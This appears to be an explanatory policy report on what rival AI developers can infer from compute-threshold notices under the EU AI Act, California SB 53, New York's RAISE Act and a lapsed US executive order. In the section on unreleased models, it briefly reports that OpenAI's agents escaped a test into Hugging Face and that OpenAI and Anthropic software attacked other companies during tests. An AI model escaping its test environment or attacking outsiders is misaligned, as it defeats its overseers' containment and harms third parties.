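# What Rivals Can Infer When an AI Developer Crosses a Reporting Threshold

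## What is a threshold-crossing notice, and why would a rival read it?

A threshold-crossing notice, or threshold notice for short, is any filing, listing or statement from which outsiders learn that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer has passed a threshold in a law or company policy, but not by how much. Several governments now base such thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model, usually 10^25 or 10^26 operations (a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros). Lawmakers wrote these rules for regulators and the public, but competitors can also read the notices, and each one gives them a little evidence of how far another company has come.

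New York's RAISE Act, for example, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it covers any developer that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must file a disclosure statement, and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires a state office to "maintain and publish a list" of those that have done so. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that the registration portal opened on 10 November 2026.

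A competitor that finds a new name on that list learns that the company has at least begun a training run above 10^26 operations. The competitor would also like to know whether the company's models are better than its own, how many months separate the two firms and whether a bigger run is on the way. The listing doesn't directly show any of this, because a company that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations appears on it in the same way as one that used ten times as many. How much the competitor can work out depends on what the threshold measures and what the competitor already believed.

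### Counting training compute

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by exposing it to data. This consists almost entirely of simple arithmetic, and a floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of that arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole of training, whereas a chip's speed is the number it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a processor that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second and would complete about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if left running for a week. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in that week would take about 530,000 such chips at full speed (own arithmetic).

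There are two usual ways to estimate the total. One starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words into which developers split their text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the factor of six. For every token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of six. In models that switch on only part of their network at a time, only the active parameters count.

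In its guidelines on the EU AI Act, the European Commission (2025) estimates the training compute of a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens as 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of New York's threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters would cross that threshold at roughly 42 trillion tokens (own arithmetic). The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but the error tends to be small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

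The other estimate starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. For language models it is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. For OpenAI's GPT-4, the inputs come from a leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis that puts the run at around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Assuming 95 days and 40% utilisation, the run would have used 25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 8.2 million seconds × 0.4, or about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP (own calculation). Utilisation of 20% would give 1.3 × 10^25, and 60% would give 3.8 × 10^25. An outsider's estimates would therefore vary by a factor of three, but the outsider could still say with some confidence that the run used between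 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

Rivals will mostly depend on the hardware estimate, because developers tend to keep the size of their models and datasets secret, while large computing clusters are hard to hide. In July 2024, xAI became the first developer with a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the A100's successor. At the peak speed the European Commission uses for this chip, 989 trillion operations per second, and again assuming 40% utilisation, such a cluster passes 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days (own calculation). Large training runs usually last two to four months, so the owner of such a cluster can cross the threshold in a run of ordinary length if it chooses to.

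A developer with enough chips for one giant run may still not use them that way, because it also needs them to serve customers and run experiments. An analyst at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 processors, and thought it "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to use around half its fleet for three months on a single run. A rival that has counted another company's chips knows what size of run the company could do, and can learn from a threshold notice that it has gone ahead with one.

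What counts toward the compute total is still somewhat vague. The European Commission wants developers to include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples they discard, but to leave out evaluations and failed experiments. It accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Heim and Koessler would have counted only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added around 1% and never more than about 14%, except in one small robotics model. That share has been growing, and Erben and colleagues report an estimate of about 20% for the later stages of DeepSeek-R1. The accounting method can determine whether a notice appears when a run ends close to the threshold, but it doesn't matter for a run at five times the threshold.

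### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

All the thresholds described so far are compute thresholds, which are fixed amounts of training compute above which a rule applies. A capability threshold is based instead on what the trained model can do. It is a level of dangerous ability, such as skill at automated hacking, that triggers a rule or a company policy once tests show that a model has reached it.

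In 2023 and 2024, a United States executive order and the EU AI Act set thresholds for training compute, at 10^26 and 10^25 operations respectively, though lawmakers worried about dangerous models would presumably prefer to regulate the models themselves. Heim and Koessler defended both thresholds on practical grounds. Training compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets. Evading a threshold is also hard, because a developer who cuts compute while keeping its methods fixed will end up with a weaker model. Finally, larger training runs cost more, so a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost at about $7 million for a 10^25 run and $70 million for a 10^26 run, based on what they call an optimistic rental price.

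Compute thresholds also rest on scaling laws, the finding that models predict text better as training compute grows. Better prediction tends to bring broader ability. Heim and Koessler cautioned that compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but only loosely at each step. They therefore recommended using compute only as an initial filter to pick out the models worth examining, then using capability tests to decide which precautions each one needs.

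The links have weakened since then. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes, but maintains that nothing better is currently available. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object that a training threshold misses two increasingly important sources of current systems' abilities: the software around a model and the computing power that runs it after training. Erben and colleagues also think the connection has weakened, but still regard compute as the best measure available before deployment. They advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 because the lower one had begun to cover models of an earlier generation.

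Developers know their training compute early, so a notice can reach a competitor while the model is still in training. Others can check the compute figure, which gives the competitor some reason to trust it. The notice is much less reliable as evidence of the model's capability than of its compute.

### Three senses of "lead"

People who say that one developer leads another may mean a lead in compute, capability or time. A lead in compute means that the developer's largest training run used more FLOP, except where the text says that it refers to the stock of chips. A lead in capability means that its best model does better on some stated test. A lead in time is the interval between the dates on which the two developers reach the same milestone, and it is undefined until someone names the milestone.

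Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, show how much these can differ. Alder has more chips, and Birch has better training methods. Each carries out one long training run at a steady pace.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Run begins | 1 February | 1 April |
| Run passes 10^26 FLOP | mid-March | 1 June |
| Run ends | 1 August | 1 July |
| Total training compute | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
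| Finished model's score on a hacking test | 60 | 70 |

Alder leads Birch in compute by a factor of about 2.7, but Birch leads in capability by ten points. Alder is two and a half months ahead if the milestone is 10^26 FLOP, while Birch is a month ahead if the milestone is a finished model that scores at least 60.

Converting the compute lead into months using the industry's growth rate doesn't help either. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a 2.7-fold lead equals roughly seven months (own calculation), which matches neither of the intervals above. A third company that saw only Alder's threshold notice in March and Birch's in June might well conclude that Alder was the competitor to worry about. It would be right about compute, but wrong if its concern was hacking ability, where Birch was ahead.

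### What a yes or no can change

How much an observer learns from a notice depends on what the observer already believed. Statisticians call the probability assigned before seeing the evidence the prior, and the probability assigned afterward the posterior. If a competitor thinks there is a 50% chance that another company has crossed 10^26 FLOP, and then sees a trustworthy notice, its posterior is close to 100%. The answer to a yes-or-no question like this one, where both answers were equally likely, provides one bit of information. If the competitor had already been 95% sure, it would have gained far less than one bit from the same notice.

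Real uncertainty can come close to the balanced case. Anthropic has not published the training compute of Claude Opus 4, but Epoch AI estimates that it was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range it labels speculative. The 10^26 threshold splits that range into two doublings. For an observer who thinks each doubling equally likely, a notice about this model would give one bit of information and narrow the range to between 1 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP (own calculation). Epoch AI's best guess is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so an observer who shares that view would already think the model had probably crossed the threshold and would learn somewhat less from the notice.

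Rivals' expectations also change as the industry grows. In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. Two months later, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cited estimates of two publicly available models above 10^26 and about 30 above 10^25. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. If the middle projection is close to right, few people will be surprised to see a famous laboratory on New York's list when the law takes effect, though an unfamiliar name would be more surprising.

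Alder's run and Birch's would produce the same "yes" on a yes-or-no notice, so the first question is whether a rival can still infer much about the size of a lead from other evidence, such as chip counts and dates. The second is whether a series of notices from a developer that keeps training large models would reveal its training cadence, meaning how often it starts or finishes a large run. The answers matter because, in many formal models of technological races, a competitor's choice between caution and speed depends on how far ahead or behind it believes it is.

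## Who is told of a crossing, and when?

Regulators usually learn of a crossing before rivals do, and in more detail. Under the EU AI Act, a developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which can be before training starts. The notice has to include how much compute the developer expects to use. California has no equivalent duty. Developers there publish certain documents when they release a model or once they become large enough, and outsiders can sometimes infer from them that a model has passed 10^26 FLOP.

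A direct notice is a message that a developer must send to an authority because it has crossed a threshold or is about to. A public trace is anything outsiders can see as a result of the crossing, such as a safety framework on a company's website, a report accompanying a new model, a registration or a place on an official list. Most direct notices are confidential, so rivals have to rely on public traces, which often appear months after the crossing.

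### What the European Commission receives

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is called the systemic-risk presumption. The provider, meaning the company that puts such a model on the market under its own name, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

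Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the condition or, if earlier, the day it becomes known that it will. The EU revised the Act in July 2026, but the two-week rule is still in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the changes as mostly later deadlines for high-risk systems.

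The earlier of the two starting points will usually apply. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission reasons that companies can predict the total compute for a large run because they allocate chips well before it starts. It asks providers to estimate their compute before starting the main pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks begin. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

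Alder, the invented company, began its training run on 1 February and eventually used 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If it settled the size of the run on 10 January, its notice to the Commission would be due by 24 January, eight days before training began. The run would pass 10^25 FLOP around 5 February and 10^26 in mid-March (own calculation). If Alder released the model on 1 October, a rival that relied on documents published at release would learn of the crossing more than eight months after the Commission did.

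Some notices will come much later in a model's life. A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute, even after release, because the Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a few months later spends another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. That brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, so the company must notify the Commission even though it hasn't started a new pre-training run.

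The direct notice also gives much more detail than a yes or no. The Commission asks the provider to report the estimated compute to two significant figures (its example is 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and to describe how it made the estimate. The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, so the true figure in that example could be between about 1.6 and 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP (own calculation).

A provider can reveal still more by contesting the classification. It may argue that its model, though above the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission wants such arguments to include actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises adding the number of parameters, the number of training examples and the training techniques. Sending these arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects them, the extra duties apply from the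 moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider.

A competitor could answer most of its questions about compute and many of its questions about capability from a file of this kind, but it has no right to see one. Article 78 of the Act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets and confidential business information it obtains through supervision, and the guidelines repeat this obligation. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, also encourages informal contact with them during training, so it may know about a run in some detail before the formal notice arrives.

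### What counts as a new model in the EU

The Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. The model's lifecycle begins when that run begins and includes any further development by the same provider, before or after release. A company could launch a chatbot in March, a version with better reasoning in June and a compressed, cheaper version in September, all from one run, and have only one model to notify. This limits what rivals could infer about training cadence from a series of notices.

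The Commission could have drawn the line elsewhere. One of the studies that the European Commission (2025) collected to help it apply the Act proposed deciding whether a modified model is new by looking at changes in its behaviour. Under such a test, a major upgrade might count as a new model even without a new pre-training run. The guidelines instead use an event that the developer can date precisely, though outsiders usually can't.

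According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a different company that modifies the model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of additional training. If the original had high-impact capabilities, a modification of this size also triggers a notice. A company could therefore become a provider of a systemic-risk model without training one from scratch, and a rival that saw only its name could not tell whether it had built a model or modified one.

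When a developer merges the parameters of existing models, the compute used to train them counts toward the new model's total, but the compute used to train a large model does not count toward the total of a small model trained to imitate it (distillation). The small model could therefore fall below 10^25 FLOP and need no notice of its own, even though much of its ability came from a model well above the threshold.

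### The public list

Rivals' best chance of seeing a crossing in the EU is the list required by Article 52(6). The Commission must make sure that "a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk is published" and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets. The list is supposed to cover models, whereas New York's names companies. Article 52(6) sets no deadline for publication and does not specify whether an entry must include the provider's name, the date of the notice or the amount of compute.

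No official list of systemic-risk models could be found as of December 2026, sixteen months after the notification duty took effect. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026), presented a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but did not mention a list of systemic-risk models. For now, rivals can't learn anything from Article 52(6).

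If a list appears, readers may learn little about timing from its first entries. The Commission expected providers that were already training systemic-risk models on 2 August 2025, for later release, to notify it within two weeks of that date, so runs that crossed the threshold in April and in July could both have led to notices in mid-August. Providers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the list showed notification dates, readers could use them to time a developer's training only if it distinguished these transitional cases from ordinary ones.

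A place on the list also wouldn't prove that a model had crossed 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider can request a reassessment only after six months. A model above the threshold could be missing from the list because the Commission had accepted its provider's arguments against designation, or because the provider had failed to notify the Commission. Article 52(6) doesn't require the Commission to tell rivals why each model is listed.

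Rivals can also learn a little from the Commission's enforcement work. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties. A list of the companies that got those questions would have nearly matched a list of systemic-risk providers, but the Commission did not publish the recipients of its requests about safety, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later reported that the Commission had contacted OpenAI and Anthropic, among other companies. Both had admitted that their software attacked other companies during tests, so the requests had an obvious explanation other than a new crossing.

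Rivals may learn more from the documents that providers must prepare for their customers. Companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model are entitled to documentation, which covers the model's architecture and parameters, according to the Commission's FAQ. A rival that obtained the parameter count would still need the amount of training data to estimate the compute. Providers give details of computing resources and energy use only to authorities that ask for them. Every provider must publish a summary of its training content, but that duty applies to general-purpose models from around 10^23 FLOP, so a published summary doesn't show that a model has reached 10^25.

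### Models that never reach the market

It is still disputed whether the EU rules cover a model that its developer never releases. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Yet the guidelines call for notice before pre-training, when every model is still unreleased. The two can probably be reconciled by looking at the developer's plans. In explaining the transition in August 2025, the Commission referred to companies training models "with a view to placing" them on the market. A developer with no such plan could argue that it need not send notice.

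The question became practical in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, says the models were in internal testing and not intended for release, and argues that the Act's focus on finished products leaves a gap. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

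Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a partial answer from a Commission official. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but it considers the Act applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to lead to legal disputes. The reading also does little to provide early notice, because a model may escape and come under the Act long after its training compute passed 10^25 FLOP.

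The Commission's FAQ counts a model as placed on the market, even if the developer uses it only internally, when the processes it is used for are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights in the EU. A model that writes part of the software behind a commercial service might qualify, while a research prototype might not. A rival that hears nothing about a new model can't be sure whether its competitor hasn't trained one, has notified the Commission in confidence, or believes it has no duty to notify.

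### The American federal duty that lapsed

The United States once planned a system of direct notices much like Europe's. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful models. Until the department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies had to report current and planned training, how they protected it, who owned the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests.

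The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. At the chip speed the European Commission uses, that is about 101,000 H100s (own calculation), almost exactly the size of the cluster xAI built in 2024. So the government would have known about both the clusters and the training runs.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Companies would have told the bureau whether they had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within the next six months. The bureau could then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which restricts disclosure of information the government obtains under it, so competitors would not normally have seen the reports.

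Commerce had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The proposal would have given the American government up to six months' advance warning but would have created no public list, so regulators lost a good deal of information when it failed, while rivals lost very little.

### State laws and what they make public

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its threshold is the same as the federal order's, more than 10^26 operations, and the total includes compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes to an earlier model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model for which it has used or intends to use that much compute. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above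 $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A company doesn't have to notify the state when it crosses the threshold. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, review it at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions on its use, and large developers must add a summary of their risk assessments. Developers don't have to include the training compute in the report.

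The framework could in principle be an early sign of a crossing, since the duty to publish one begins when the first large run begins. It is a weak sign for the best-known developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks voluntarily by the middle of 2024, well before the law existed. A rival could infer more from a company's first framework, but the company might also have published it because its revenue had just passed $500 million, or because it chose to publish early.

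Transparency reports have a clearer date because they accompany a release, but many companies publish a technical report with every important model, including models below 10^26 operations. Unless the company says it is publishing the report because SB 53 requires it, a rival can't tell from the document alone that the model has crossed the threshold. California also requires a new report for a substantially modified model, even if it was built on the same pre-training run, in which case the EU would not expect a new notice.

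The state receives some information in confidence. By default, large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries can cover models the public has never seen. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so a rival would need a leak to learn their contents. Developers may also remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

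Amendments in 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. Like that law, it will require large developers to publish a safety framework, and developers releasing frontier models to publish transparency reports. The important difference for rivals is New York's official public list of registered developers, which they can check without interpreting a company's own publications.

Yet the first names won't show when those companies crossed the threshold. The registration portal opened in November 2026, so a company that passed 10^26 operations early in 2025 may well appear at about the same time as one that passed that level in December 2026. Epoch AI's estimate puts xAI's crossing in early 2025, because Grok-3 came out that February. If xAI meets the revenue test, it will register almost two years after crossing.

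A later addition to the list doesn't necessarily mean that a developer has just crossed the compute threshold. A company must pass both the compute and the revenue test, so a new name in 2028 could belong to a developer that trained its first 10^26 model in 2026 and reached $500 million in annual revenue a year later. The list also consists of developers, so a company already on it doesn't appear again when it trains another model. A rival could use the list to spot new entrants, but not to track the progress of established ones.

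According to Huxiu's analysis, Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, explicitly makes developing a model a trigger for regulation, as well as deploying it. That could bring supervision forward to the training stage. But Huxiu adds that the main disclosure duties in the state laws still depend on deployment, and that the states supervise earlier stages only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and annual outside audits. Rivals would therefore probably learn little from the Illinois measure before a model's release.

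The table summarizes the regimes. Its third column gives the earliest date the stated audience would normally learn of a crossing, which often differs from the date the model passed the threshold.

| Regime | Trigger | Date revealed | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice, Article 52(1) | More than 10^25 FLOP, reached or expected | Within two weeks of crossing or of knowing that the model will cross; often before training | European Commission, in confidence |
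| EU list, Article 52(6) | Classification as a systemic-risk model | No deadline; no official list found as of December 2026 | Public, subject to trade secrets |
| US Executive Order 14110 and proposed Commerce rule | More than 10^26 operations; the rule included runs planned within six months | Quarterly under the proposed rule; order revoked in January 2025, rule never completed by then | Federal government, in confidence |
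| California SB 53, framework | First run above 10^26 operations begun, plus revenue above $500 million | Once both conditions apply, unless the company has already published one | Public |
| California SB 53, transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model above 10^26 operations | On or before release | Public |
| New York RAISE Act, list | Run above 10^26 operations begun, plus revenue above $500 million | After the developer files; law in effect from January 2027 | Public, by company name |
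| Illinois SB 315 | Development as well as deployment | Mainly at deployment | Mainly the public, through disclosures at deployment |

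## How much information does one notice carry?

How much information a notice gives a rival depends on how likely the rival thought the crossing was. In information theory, if the rival had assigned the crossing a probability q, learning that it happened provides −log2 q bits, where log2 is the logarithm to base 2. The notice therefore provides exactly one bit if the rival thought the crossing was as likely as not. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a crossing with a probability of one quarter provides two.

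Before the answer arrives, the rival doesn't know whether it will be yes or no. Its expected gain is the average of the two gains, weighted by how likely each answer is. If p is the probability of a crossing, this average, the entropy, is

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p)

The table gives some values in bits (own calculation).

| Probability of a crossing beforehand | Gain if yes | Gain if no | Average, H(p) |
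|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

At 95%, most of the average information comes from the 5% chance of a no. A yes, the usual outcome, gives only 0.07 bits. Suppose New York's first list names five famous laboratories, and rivals had given each a 95% chance of appearing. If the rivals had treated the five as independent, all five names together would give about 0.37 bits. The name of one developer they had given a 2% chance would give 5.6 bits (own calculation).

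Bits measure how much uncertainty a notice removes, not how much the news matters. Suppose Birch will bring its next release forward only if it is at least 90% sure that Alder has passed 10^26 FLOP. If Birch starts at 85%, a notice confirming it gives Birch less than a quarter of a bit but still changes its plans. Birch could also learn several bits about the date of a run without changing its plans.

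### What the date adds

These figures apply to a notice that shows only whether a crossing happened. Many public traces also have a date, which can carry much more information. Suppose Birch is certain that Alder will pass 10^26 FLOP within two years and considers each of the 52 two-week windows in that period equally likely. An undated notice at the end of the two years would give Birch no information, because it was already sure of the crossing. A prompt, dated notice would identify one of the 52 windows and give Birch log2 52, or about 5.7 bits.

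If Birch is unsure about both the crossing and its date, the two amounts combine as H(p) + p × log2 52. With a 95% chance of a crossing, the total is 0.29 + 0.95 × 5.70, again about 5.7 bits, and nearly all of it comes from the date (own calculation). Calling a threshold notice "one bit" therefore overstates the information in an expected name on an undated list and greatly understates the information in a prompt notice with a date.

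Delay quickly reduces the information gained. If a notice can come anywhere from zero to six months after a crossing, Birch can only place the crossing within 13 windows, and its gain falls from 5.7 bits to about 2 (own calculation, ignoring the start and end of the period). For New York's first entries, the delay could be nearly two years, so the gain would be close to zero.

Birch may also already have a good idea of the date. If it knows that Alder's new chips came online in April and that Alder planned to start training immediately, perhaps only six windows are plausible. The date then adds log2 6, or about 2.6 bits.

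### When no notice appears

Rivals can also learn from months without a notice. Suppose again that Birch is certain Alder will cross within 24 months and considers each month equally likely. At the start, the chance of a crossing in the next month is 1 in 24, or 4.2%. After 12 months without a notice, only 12 months remain, so the chance is 1 in 12, or 8.3%. After 18 months, it is 1 in 6, or 16.7%.

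This result depends on Birch being certain that Alder will cross the threshold. If Birch had given Alder only a 50% chance of crossing within the two years, spread evenly over the months, twelve months without a notice would lower that chance to 33%, because Birch would have seen the same silence if Alder had never planned a large run. The chance of a crossing in the next month would still rise, but only from 2.1% to 2.8% (own calculation).

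Silence is also weak evidence if a crossing could have gone unnoticed. Let r be the probability that a crossing would become known promptly. In the first example, where Alder is certain to cross within 24 months, the probability that it has already crossed unnoticed after twelve silent months is

(1 − r) / (2 − r)

This probability is zero if r is 100%, 9% if r is 90%, and 33% if r is 50%. If crossings never become known, it is 50%, the same as what Birch would have believed without watching (own calculation).

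The EU has not yet published its list, so its r is currently zero. Even a published list would leave some doubt, because the European Commission has to protect trade secrets. New York's list should give a much higher r, but only for developers large enough to have to file.

Product launches partly fill the gap. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period usually become public, although often well after training. Its database can't include models that nobody announces. Birch can therefore infer very little about Alder from two quiet months, but two years without a large new model would be fairly good evidence that Alder hasn't trained one.

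### What rivals can already estimate

A notice is useful to rivals only to the extent that it adds to the estimates they already have. Developers make estimation difficult by withholding information. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, with companies increasingly withholding parameter counts and dataset sizes.

Epoch AI nevertheless estimates the training compute of many models whose developers haven't disclosed it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that it prefers counting operations to working from chips and training time, which usually requires a guess about utilisation. If it has too little information for either method, it estimates compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities. For each benchmark, researchers fit a curve relating compute to score, using models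 whose compute they know. They then use the curves to find the compute that matches the model's score on each benchmark, and take the median.

To test the method, Epoch AI hid the known compute of several models and tried to recover it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP against a true figure of 3.8 × 10^25, both above the EU threshold of 10^25. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 against a true figure of 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the threshold. A rival relying on that estimate would have learned that it was too high if a reliable official list had left Qwen out.

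Benchmark scores are least helpful for estimating the training compute of recent models. Better training methods let developers reach the same scores with less compute, so a new model's scores can make its training run look larger than it was. Epoch AI also doesn't apply this method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. It includes o1 among models above 10^25 FLOP because OpenAI probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough chips for a run of that size.

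The public evidence is patchy. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 contains 33 models that were probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Only nine have estimates that Epoch AI labels high-precision, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and eight have no numerical estimate (own count). Another 22 models probably fell below the threshold, but Epoch AI couldn't confidently rule out that they had crossed it.

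Epoch AI uses three confidence levels for its wider database, each with a 90% range. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The table shows how many bits a yes-or-no answer about a threshold would add on average at each level, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (own calculation).

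| Best estimate of training compute | Confident (factor of 3) | Likely (factor of 10) | Speculative (factor of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Twice the threshold | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Five times the threshold | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Secrecy thus makes notices more valuable to rivals. A notice adds almost nothing if the developer publishes its model's size and data and ends up at five times the threshold, but it could add three quarters of a bit if the developer publishes neither. The last column may overstate the gain, because each label reflects the least certain of three figures: training compute, parameters and dataset size. GPT-4 is Epoch AI's example of a speculative entry, but leaked hardware details narrow its training compute to well within a factor of 31.

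Satellite images improve the estimates further. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers look for the cooling units, backup generators and substations of large data centres. They use the cooling capacity to estimate how much power the computers draw, then divide that by the power each chip needs to get an approximate number of chips. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document implied almost exactly the same figure. About 80% of the time, the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

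The whole Omaha site has the computing power of about 199,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. At the chip speed and utilisation assumed earlier for xAI's cluster, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days. In 100 days, roughly the length of recent frontier runs, it would reach 6.8 × 10^26 (own calculation). Lower-precision arithmetic might double that figure, and a developer could combine several sites. Still, a rival that knew a developer had trained a model only at Omaha could use the site's chips to estimate an approximate upper limit on the training compute, and a threshold notice would give it a lower limit.

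The rival often doesn't know who trained which model, or where. The Omaha entry lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that arrangements for particular data centres are often secret. Its database also covers only an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity as of December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

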